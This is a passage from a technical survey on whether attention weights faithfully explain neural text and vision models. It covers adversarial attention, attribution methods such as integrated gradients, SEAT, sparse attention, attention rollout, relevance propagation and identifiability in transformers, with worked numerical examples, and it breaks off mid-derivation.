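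The adversaries' weights were much worse guides on SST and IMDB, even worse than equal weights. The SST score of 0.592 is below the 0.667 that a model would get by labeling every sentence positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the alternative weights aren't equally good explanations, even when they come from a model with the same predictions.

On Anaemia, however, the adversary's weights did as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest this is because most of the examples are positive and tend to contain a few telltale words, and because this adversary stayed closer to the original, with a divergence of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That difference in divergence seems too small to explain the result alone, since 0.58 is still more than four fifths of the maximum. A discharge summary in this dataset averages 2,188 words and may well indicate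 the type of anaemia several times, in which case two models could attend to different but equally good evidence.

By their own standard, truly alternative weights should be equally useful as guides, and in this case they were. This exception contradicts any general claim that the original weights are better than their rivals, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that attention gives one explanation among several. The Diabetes result is weaker evidence for either side than the table suggests, because the adversary was less accurate than the original classifier, and its weights were still better guides than equal weights.

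The IMDB result can also count against attention. The adversary is a complete, accurate classifier that computes its own weights, so the objection to Jain and Wallace's substituted weights doesn't apply to it. Yet the words it highlights are poor evidence for the label, so anyone who read its heatmap as a list of reasons would be misled. Researchers built it to behave this way, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this behavior. Still, it shows that a heatmap isn't trustworthy merely because the model computed the weights.

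### Informative vectors, uninformative words

An adversary can probably classify reviews correctly while attending to the wrong words because its LSTM carries evidence from other words into the vectors it attends to. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) provide some support for this in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They asked whether the vectors with the largest weights are the most informative about the model's output, regardless of which words those vectors stand for.

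They ranked each text's vectors by attention weight, then pooled vectors of the same rank across all the texts. For each pool, they estimated the mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the output. They then compared the pools' ranking by attention with their ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts disagreements near the top more heavily.

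With Bahdanau and colleagues' scoring method, tau averaged 0.80 across all datasets and types of network, and 0.92 for LSTMs. With dot-product scores, which transformers use, it averaged 0.45. These figures aren't directly comparable to Jain and Wallace's, because they describe ranks pooled over a whole dataset rather than the words of a single text. Attention was also less reliable when the weights were nearly equal, so small colour differences on a heatmap deserve little trust.

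Wen and colleagues then trained adversaries by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, with somewhat milder settings than in the guide test. Tau fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, which they took as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation. Together with the guide test, this result suggests that an adversary's weights can correctly identify the informative vectors even when the words at those positions carry little information about the label. Attention could then describe fairly well what the last layer used but be a bad account of what mattered in the text.

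They also tried to train adversaries for question answering and SNLI, but the method didn't produce clearly different attention on either task. This supports Vashishth and colleagues' view that results from single-text tasks don't automatically carry over to tasks like these, although a failed search can't prove that no such adversary exists.

### Why not use an attribution method?

Bastings and Filippova thought much of this effort was misdirected. They observed that most studies in the debate are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers designed attribution methods for that purpose. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the vectors have already mixed. Bastings and Filippova also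 asked why researchers who check attention against gradients don't just use the gradients.

Convenience is a weak defense of attention as an explanation, because gradients are also fast to compute and take about one extra line of code. Even in translation, where attention heatmaps first became popular, attribution methods matched source words to translated words better than attention did, according to work by Ding and colleagues that Bastings and Filippova cite.

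Attribution methods can also avoid some faults of the simple measures that Jain and Wallace used. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline input, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input. The attribution of input i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope with respect to input i along the line

where xᵢ is the real value and bᵢ the baseline value. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the ordinary gradient is zero at x = 2 because the function stops rising at x = 1. Between 0 and 2, however, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The method correctly gives x credit for the whole output.

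Integrated gradients also handles two redundant inputs whose sum is capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, the output reaches the cap halfway along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope for each input is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each input gets the average, 0.5, as its attribution instead of zero.

However, the answer depends on the baseline. In the first example, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 makes the attribution zero, because the function is flat from 1 to 2. Both attributions are valid, but a baseline of 0 represents the absence of the input, whereas 1 is already enough to produce the same output. Users of the method have to choose which comparison they want, and for words the choice is seldom obvious.

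*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon et al., 2022), a review of the debate, offers two replies to Bastings and Filippova. The first is that models learn attention anyway to improve their performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. The second is that the dispute has prompted researchers to develop attention that explains decisions better. These are reasons to continue the research, but they don't give developers a reason to prefer ordinary attention heatmaps now.

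A stronger reply to the advice to use an attribution method is that these methods give different answers, so a developer who gives up attention still has to choose among them. Bibal and colleagues describe a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods agreed only slightly with one another. Bibal and colleagues also cite evidence that gradients and LIME can mislead.

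Bastings and Filippova did not endorse a specific method, and they conceded that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", since it can't show how words combine. They also accepted that attention may be useful to others for other purposes, and cited an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. Their argument is hard to rebut for the purpose they specified, as long as the developer tests the chosen method on the model in question.

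The two approaches can also be combined. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by the output's sensitivity to that weight and counts negative sensitivities as zero. Grad-SAM resembles the ranking that beat plain attention in all of Serrano and Smith's models.

### Facts in dispute and the word "explanation"

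Both sides accept that attention agrees poorly with other measures in LSTM classifiers and that different weights can give the same predictions. Some of the remaining disagreement is factual, such as how far the results extend to other tasks and networks. Bibal and colleagues say this is hard to judge because most papers test one or two tasks of their own choosing, on different networks. Testing on common tasks and networks would help to settle it.

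For Wiegreffe and Pinter, whether an explanation has to be the only one depends on how "explanation" is defined. More experiments of this kind can't settle that question. If an explanation is a plausible story about a decision, a second plausible story doesn't rule out the first, and people should judge how good each one is. If an explanation has to show how the model as a whole gets from input to output, they agreed that Jain and Wallace's demand for a single explanation makes sense. Reading the attention weights isn't enough to understand a model that can make the same prediction with very different weights.

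A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagined a system that bases its rain forecasts on an angry god of thunder. That explanation sounds absurd, but the designer needs it to correct the system.

Researchers have since questioned even the point on which the original opponents agreed. Because attribution methods disagree with one another, Neely and colleagues concluded that an explanation shouldn't be tested by whether it agrees with other methods. According to a review by Bibal and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proposed that the whole debate was premature because researchers had no good definition of an explanation or way of evaluating one. Bibal and colleagues themselves wrote that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

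Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, went further than Jain and Wallace. They used a philosophical account on which X causally explains Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way. The change must be "surgical", meaning that it affects nothing else that could influence Y. They argued that nobody can change attention in this way, because its connection with the output can't be isolated from the rest of the network. They concluded that attention layers can't provide causal explanations of text models.

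That conclusion seems too strong. A program can overwrite an attention weight and hold the word vectors fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, and any later difference is then an effect of the change. Such an experiment can't show how the model would behave if it had learned to compute the new weight itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with adversarially trained models, but the training changed everything else in the model too. The two experiments address different causal questions, and much of the dispute comes from treating those questions as the same.

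Grimsley and colleagues also pointed out that explanations needn't be causal. For example, arithmetic shows why a 179-word review has so many equivalent sets of weights, and this explains why the output is stable without relying on any word as the cause.

### How recent work puts the question

Philosophical work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, sets a more demanding standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to be falsifiable, to trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and to describe what happens in the network, not just offer a useful rule of thumb. An attention heatmap can't meet this standard alone, because it doesn't show how the vectors were computed or what later layers did with their average.

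A complete explanation can also be useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts a description of the network's whole computation as a valid explanation, but one that compresses nothing and gives a person little insight. Heatmaps, by contrast, are simple but incomplete. On this view, an explanation should be judged by how much accuracy it gives up for simplicity, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's case for measuring degrees of faithfulness.

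Attention may not be the right part of a network to describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that obvious components, such as neurons and attention heads, often don't correspond to distinct functions. An accurate description of one head might therefore describe only parts of several processes.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) restates the dispute for language models as a contrast between descriptive and causal claims. The descriptive claim is easy to defend, because the weights set how much of each vector enters an average. The causal claim, that changing the weights would change the model's behaviour in the expected way, has to be tested, and the earlier studies mostly tested classifiers.

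Researchers outside this specialist debate now use Wiegreffe and Pinter's modest phrase as a general justification for heatmaps. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, mentions the controversy and then reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation of a model's inner workings. The review by Bibal and colleagues describes no such consensus, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against a single answer for all models. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* relies on the same phrase but supports it with an erasure test of its own model. This is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's recommendation to test each model on its own task before trusting its weights.

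## Can training make attention weights a more faithful account?

Training can bring attention weights closer to other measures of importance, often with little loss of accuracy, but no method so far makes a weight a reliable measure of what a word contributed. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whatever its attention weights are. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that it does not encourage the network to keep information about a word in the vector at that word's position. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2019 that training can even make a model's attention weights favor words other than the ones it uses.

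### Distinct vectors, and vectors close to their words

An LSTM can give the words of a text such similar vectors that moving attention between them hardly changes the output. To address this, Mohankumar and colleagues modified the LSTM and trained it to produce diverse vectors (*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, 2020). They reported that attention weights then agreed better with gradient-based measures of word importance.

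Diverse vectors make attention weights more likely to affect the output, but don't guarantee it. For example, if the final layer adds up the two numbers in a vector, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both score 2 even though they are perpendicular, so moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output.

A distinct vector may also say little about its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tried to strengthen that link in four ways. All of them use the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word before the LSTM reads the text:

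- append the embedding to the LSTM's vector;
- add the embedding to the vector;
- penalise the squared distance between the two;
- hide 15% of the words and train the network to predict them as well as the label.

The first two give the final layer access to the word's own information but don't force the layer to use it. The distance penalty is stricter. At the extreme, it makes every vector equal its embedding, and the network becomes Jain and Wallace's version without an LSTM, where attention agreed much better with gradients. But such a network can't represent how "not" changes the meaning of "good" after it. Predicting hidden words has a different drawback, because the network has to infer them from their neighbours and so learns to pass information between positions as well as to keep track of each word.

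Tutek and Šnajder tested the result by shuffling the trained classifiers' attention weights. They counted worse predictions as evidence in favour of attention, because fewer alternative sets of weights then lead to the same decision. They concluded that their methods lend credibility to attention as a faithful account of recurrent classifiers' decisions.

The shuffling test shows whether the weights matter as a whole, but not whether they rank the words correctly. Tutek and Šnajder also define the relevant words as those a human reader would judge relevant, though Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

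### Training for stability

Another group of methods trains a model to withstand small disturbances of its attention. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, used adversarial training, which works as follows:

1. Compute how the error changes with each word's attention score.
2. Shift the scores by a small, fixed total amount in the direction that increases the error fastest.
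3. Train the network to give the right answer with the shifted scores too.

In the translation of "the man slept", the scores were 2, 1 and 0, and all the evidence for *l'* came from "man". The most damaging shift of total length 1 changes the scores to about 2.66, 0.25 and 0.09. The weight on "man" falls from 0.245 to 0.077, which reduces the evidence for *l'* from 0.98 to 0.31. A network that must withstand such shifts needs stronger evidence, or evidence in more than one place.

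Kitada and Iyatomi also built a variant, Attention iAT, that computes the shifts from the differences between words' scores. They used the same kind of classifier as Jain and Wallace and compared their methods with earlier forms of adversarial training on ten datasets. Attention iAT performed best on nine, and its weights correlated more strongly with gradient importance on all ten.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) got less consistent results in *SEAT*, where they tested Attention iAT on other datasets and networks. Compared with ordinary attention, it raised F1 in 5 of 12 combinations of dataset and network and lowered it in the other 7. With bidirectional LSTMs, the tested networks closest to Kitada and Iyatomi's own, it raised F1 on 3 of the 4 datasets.

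Hu and colleagues' method, SEAT (stable and explainable attention), searches for replacement attention weights that meet three conditions. The predictions must stay close to those made with the original weights. The words with the largest weights must mostly stay the same. Small changes to the new weights must have little effect on the prediction.

They measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction changes without the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, which is how much it changes when only those words remain. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. These are the results on SST, where BERT is a transformer that reads text in both directions:

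| Network | Attention | F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | ordinary | 0.811 | 5.744 | 0.001 |
| RNN | SEAT | 0.813 | 6.016 | 0.000 |
| BiLSTM | ordinary | 0.809 | 5.182 | 0.255 |
| BiLSTM | SEAT | 0.802 | 5.435 | 0.000 |
| BERT | ordinary | 0.912 | 0.003 | 0.310 |
| BERT | SEAT | 0.907 | 0.497 | 0.000 |

SEAT improved both measures in all 12 combinations of dataset and network that Hu and colleagues tested, which is fairly good evidence that the highlighted words became better guides to the prediction. F1 never fell by more than 0.008 in their comparison, which used a slightly different set of tasks.

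It is less clear that stability is the reason, or that it is a sign of faithfulness. Equal weights on every word would be stable but explain nothing. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, replacing "film" and "horrible" with "movie" and "terrible" changed a classifier's prediction from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. Since the classifier's decision changed, a faithful heatmap may well have to change too. With SEAT, the prediction stayed 98.9% negative, so a stable heatmap made more sense.

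SEAT's second condition also ties the new weights to the old ones. If the original attention highlighted the wrong words, a method that must keep most of those words highlighted will preserve the mistake.

The third condition has a limitation in a two-label classifier. If the weights change by δ₁, …, δₙ, the weighted sum of the scores changes by δ₁s₁ + … + δₙsₙ, whatever the starting weights were. Because Hu and colleagues' definition replaces only the weights, new weights can make the output steadier only by moving the sum to a flatter part of the sigmoid, which makes the prediction more confident.

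Tutek and Šnajder want the output to change when the attention weights change, while Hu and colleagues want it to stay stable. The two aims are compatible if small changes to the weights have little effect and large changes have a large effect. But a classifier with the same vector at every position would also meet Hu and colleagues' stability condition, as long as the changed weights still summed to 1, even though its weights would explain nothing about its decisions.

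### Forcing most weights to zero

Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can return exact zeros, so a heatmap can leave words out. (Language models also use sparse attention for speed, but here the aim is a shorter list of highlighted words.) One such function, sparsemax, subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1.2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.6 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14.

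Giving a word a weight of zero does not remove any information about it that neighbouring vectors hold. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found only a weak relationship between words and the vectors at the same positions on three text classification tasks, with or without sparse attention. They concluded that sparsity may even make attention less credible as a tool for understanding a model.

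This seems to conflict with Neely and Schouten's finding that sparse weights agreed much better with other measures of importance. But they compared only the words with non-zero weights. Attention may rank those words well and still give zero weight to words whose information reached the classifier through neighbouring words.

### Attention trained to follow blocks of text

More recent work builds interpretability into language models. In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, on a single book. An algorithm divided the text into blocks of 2 to 10 tokens, starting a new block where neighbouring tokens' vectors were dissimilar. Training then penalised attention between blocks, more heavily the further apart they were. In the best version, with layers numbered from 0 to 11, the penalty's strength in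 layer ℓ was (ℓ/11)⁵, which is 0.02 in layer 5, 0.62 in layer 10 and 1 in layer 11.

Diederich measured any loss in prediction quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and used a score called fidelity to measure how closely attention followed the blocks. The fidelity score doesn't measure faithfulness.

| Penalty | Perplexity | Fidelity to blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 0.119 |
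| Rising steeply in the last layers | 7.87 | 0.194 |
| Equal in all layers | 9.27 | 0.509 |

The steep schedule raises perplexity by only 4%, but it also changes attention much less than an equal penalty does. Diederich reads the low fidelity as useful flexibility, but also writes that the penalty mathematically ensures block structure in the late layers. A penalty can only discourage attention between blocks, not rule it out the way the transformer decoder's mask rules out attention to later words. In Diederich's example sentence, fidelity was 0.62 in the first layer, which had no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, which had the full penalty.

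The blocks aren't always sensible units. The example sentence ends with "triggering an automated safety alert", and the algorithm put "an automated" in one block and "safety alert" in the next. The first of these blocks had reached the limit of ten tokens.

Diederich's main argument for faithfulness is that the attention weights contribute directly to the model's computation, so there is "no gap between explanation and mechanism". But attention weights also contribute directly in every other model with soft attention, including the one in the translation example, where the word with the largest weight supplied none of the evidence for *l'*.

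Testing the claim would require changing or removing a highlighted block and comparing the effect with the block's attention weight. Diederich measured perplexity, how spread out attention was, and fidelity to the blocks. Diederich acknowledged that the attention measures don't directly assess interpretability and proposed that experts examine the patterns. Without interventions, an expert review would test only whether the patterns are plausible.

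### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, separate the two properties that Diederich treats as one. They call it nativeness when the parts that an explanation mentions belong to the computation that produces the output. Faithfulness requires two other conditions:

- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. If a word's score implies that removing it will lower the output by 1.5, and the output falls by 1.4, the error is 0.1.
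- **Validity:** the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered. Otherwise the effect may only show how the model handles strange inputs.

They applied these ideas to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It learned by filling in words that a special mask token had replaced. The mask token therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position", which makes it a better baseline than a list of zeros.

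Steerling-8B contains attention layers, but Madsen and colleagues don't use the attention weights to explain its outputs. They attribute an output to input words by integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. This solves much, but not all, of the baseline problem. The model trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to word. The points between them are mixtures that don't correspond to any token, although Madsen and colleagues write that the path consists of states the model trained on.

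Integrated gradients can also disagree with the effect of removing an input. If two inputs are redundant, each gets half the credit, even though removing either one alone changes nothing. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the change in output when the mask replaces a word, but they compute integrated gradients instead. None of their four interpretability metrics compares integrated gradients with that change.

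Their guarantee is stronger for concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone". Just before the output, the model splits its internal vector into a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The last step is linear, so each part's contribution to an output score can be calculated exactly. If a concept contributes 0.7, deleting it and keeping everything else fixed lowers the score by 0.7.

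This exactness alone doesn't make the concepts informative. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so even random concept vectors would add up correctly. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the model to rely less on the remainder, and found that 89% of the output passed through the concepts after instruction training. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which are three times as numerous as the roughly 33,000 labelled ones, so the share that passed through labelled concepts is smaller.

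To measure how the concept layer affects performance, they trained smaller models with and without it across a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the layer has a small effect on how performance scales and that the penalty does not grow with compute. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The instruction-trained version averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 to 55.4 for five others. These comparisons don't isolate how much interpretability lowers scores, because the models also differ in training data and design.

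An early attempt to steer the model shows why validity matters. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's learned direction to the model's internal vectors to make it write about that concept. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition, which they attributed to the absence of such additions in training. When they later included additions of this kind in training, the average score for expressing the intended concept rose only from 1.208 to 1.244 out of 2, but the score for text quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. The concept directions had been part of the model's computation from the start, but that alone hadn't made its response to them predictable.

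## What does an attention map leave out in a transformer with many layers?

An attention map shows how a head divides its weight among the positions in a text, but not what the vectors at those positions contain. In a model with many layers, those vectors no longer stand for single words. Madsen and colleagues therefore had good reason not to explain Steerling-8B's outputs with its attention weights.

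### Content and sign

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two items whose values, at full weight, would change the output by 0.1 and −3. The first item contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes 0.1 × −3 = −0.30, so the output falls by 0.21. The attention map shows 90% of the attention on the first item, although the second has more than three times the effect, in the opposite direction.

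Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole product instead of the weight alone. They wrote a head's output at one position as

output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

where f(x₁) is the first token's value vector after the head's final multiplication. The size of a token's contribution is the length of the vector αf(x), which is 0.09 for the first item in the example and 0.30 for the second.

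They tried this on BERT-base, which has 144 heads, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was 22% of its mean, so the weight is often a rough guide to the size of a contribution. It is a poor guide for the special tokens that BERT's input format adds to every text: a classification token at the start and a separator after each passage. Heads give these tokens and punctuation marks very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. The more weight the separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary tokens showed almost no such relationship (−0.06).

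BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. A heatmap of the weights therefore misses most of this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained transformers to translate German into English and used attention to match each English word with a German one. They picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. These are the error rates, on which 0 is perfect:

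| Layer and step | Largest weight | Longest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, at the step that writes the English word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Best layer, one step later | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Average of all layers, one step later | 68.5 | 60.4 |

Vector lengths helped in every comparison, but the choice of step and layer mattered more. When the network had just received "a" and was about to output "student", heads in the early layers attended to *ein*, while those in later layers attended to *Schüler*. Pairing an early layer's weights with the word about to be output therefore gives an alignment that is off by one word. The error rate of 25.0 was also lower than that of a gradient-based method by Ding and colleagues, so attribution methods don't always align words better than attention does.

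A length has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for this problem by removing the item with the largest score and checking whether the model's confidence in its answer moves in the direction the score implies. Attention weights are never negative, so they fail the test whenever removing the most-attended item makes the model more confident.

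In networks with a recurrent or convolutional encoder and in two simple models that answer questions about images, attention weights failed 31% of the time on average, compared with 43% for random scores. In two transformers that answer questions about images, attention weights failed 45% of the time and random scores 47%. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because those transformers handled different tasks from most of the simpler models. But failures also rose when Liu and colleagues added layers to text classifiers.

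This is a failure only if a highlighted item is meant to support the answer. People usually read heatmaps that way, but an attention weight doesn't indicate whether an item supports the answer. One of the test reviews describes a restaurant with both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and a map of attention weights shows both phrases in the same colour.

The lack of a sign isn't the whole problem. Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient, which here means the output's sensitivity to that weight, and then repeated the test with only the gradient's sign or only its size:

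| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × full gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

They emphasised the sign, but the size alone, which makes every score positive, did at least as well on all three datasets. The size probably helped by putting a more influential item at the top of the ranking. Attention weights therefore fail this test partly because they rank the wrong item first, and partly because they don't show the direction of its effect.

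### Positions and words

Above the first layer, the vector at each position combines information from several words, so attention to a position is no longer attention to a single word. The vector still contains information about its own word because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, an addition called a residual connection.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the words. For each layer they average the heads' weights into one table, A. They then replace it with

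(A + I) / 2

where I is the identity table, which gives each position a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on everything else. It represents the residual connection. Multiplying the adjusted tables of all the layers gives the attention rollout, which states how much each final position draws on each input word.

Suppose a classifier with two layers reads "not good" and decides from the vector at "good". With invented weights:

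| Layer and position | Weights on "not" and "good" | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, "good" | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.95 |

The map of the second layer alone gives "not" a weight of 0.1. But information from "not" can reach the final vector by two routes. It can stay at its own position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Or it can move to the position of "good" in layer 1 and stay there, which contributes 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The rollout for "not" is the sum, 0.315, and "good" gets the remaining 0.685.

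To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the output. The table gives the rank correlation between these effects and the attention of the classification token:

| Layer | Attention weights | Rollout up to this layer |
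|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In the last layer, which people might choose to display, rollout is a much better guide than the attention weights. But the weights of the first layer, where positions still correspond to words, do almost as well as the full rollout. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow through them, scored 0.70.

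Rollout improved the correlation with gradients only slightly in a larger pretrained model, a compressed version of BERT. On 100 sentences that the model classified by sentiment, the correlation was 0.09 for the last layer's weights and 0.13 for rollout.

### What rollout still ignores

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the values' content and sign. It also averages away differences between heads and omits the feed-forward networks, which transform each position's vector between attention layers. If a word pushes the output up along one route and down along another, rollout adds the two routes' weights, when their effects should cancel.

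The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also an assumption. In a real layer, the proportions depend on the lengths of the two vectors that the layer adds. The split can change which word appears more important. In the "not good" example, leaving out the residual connection raises the share of "not" from 0.315 to 0.56, which puts it ahead of "good". Over 12 layers, repeated halving leaves 1/4,096 of the total for the route that follows the residual connection through every layer, whatever the real proportions are.

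Rollout also favours early tokens in language models that write text from left to right, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last token. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for this before applying rollout, and warned that their method makes many simplifying assumptions.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) analyses how rollout spreads attention through transformers, but includes a similar caveat: words such as "influence" refer to the rollout tables, not to the exact changes in the model's vectors.

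Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared heatmaps for four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They deleted pixels from each image, starting with the highlighted ones, and averaged the network's confidence as pixels were removed, so a lower score is better. A small vision transformer explained by rollout scored 0.211. The other three networks, explained by the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

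Those scores came from replacing deleted pixels with zeros. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed. A third method, RISE, masks random parts of the image and records how the output changes. It scored about 0.1 on every network in the test with zeros. Rollout therefore wasn't the best available explanation even for the vision transformer, and its advantage over Grad-CAM depended on how the deleted pixels were replaced.

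### Relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, work backwards from the output through the whole network. They give the score of one label a relevance of 1, then divide it layer by layer among the parts that produced it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 0.6 and 0.2.

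Residual connections make relevance hard to divide because they add two branches, whose values can be large and nearly cancel. If the branches supply 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives them 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares so that each branch gets a total between zero and the relevance available. Here, each gets about 0.5. This prevents very large shares, but it gives nearly equal positive relevance to the branch that raised the sum and the branch that lowered it.

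They then build a table for each layer that resembles a rollout table:

- rollout: I + average over heads of the attention weights
- relevance propagation: I + average over heads of the positive part of (gradient × relevance)

Both methods multiply the tables across layers, though this version of rollout omits the division by 2. Rollout gives the same map for every label because attention weights don't depend on the label. Relevance propagation can produce different maps for "cat" and "dog" from the same picture. Each map shows only positive relevance, so a user has to look at the maps for other labels to find evidence against "cat".

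Chefer and colleagues reported a clear advantage over earlier methods. Some of their tests compared the maps with the outlines of objects or with passages that people had marked as reasons for a label. Those tests measure whether an explanation is plausible to people, but a model may recognise a boat by the water around it. Their tests that removed pixels from images test faithfulness more directly.

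Liu and colleagues' removal test provides an independent comparison on their two transformers:

| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.454 |
| Rollout | 0.434 |
| Attention weight × vector length, last layer | 0.423 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 |
| Attention weight × gradient, last layer | 0.287 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.265 |
| Attention weight × gradient, all layers | 0.212 |

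The best method in the table, a later one by Chefer and colleagues, combines weights and gradients across all layers without propagating relevance. The gradients therefore seem to account for most of the advantage over rollout. But even this method got the direction wrong for about one input in five.

Integrated gradients did little better than random scores on these transformers, although it failed only 10% of the time on the simpler models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions. Relevance propagation, for instance, depends on a rule for dividing the total. The paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

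### Different weights with the same head output

Very different attention weights can leave the output of a single-layer classifier unchanged, because only one weighted sum has to stay the same. The requirement is stricter for a transformer head, where every number in the output vector has to stay the same. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that many different sets of weights can still meet this requirement when the text is long.

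Take four tokens with value vectors of two numbers each:

| Token | Value vector | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both sets of weights give (0.5, 0.5). Taking 0.1 of weight from C removes (0.1, 0.1) from the output, and adding 0.1 to each of A and B restores it. This requires another 0.1 of weight, which can come from D because D's value vector is zero.

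In general, let V be the table of value vectors, with one row per token, and α the list of weights. The head's output is αV. Adding a change δ to the weights leaves the output the same if

δV = 0 and δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ = 0

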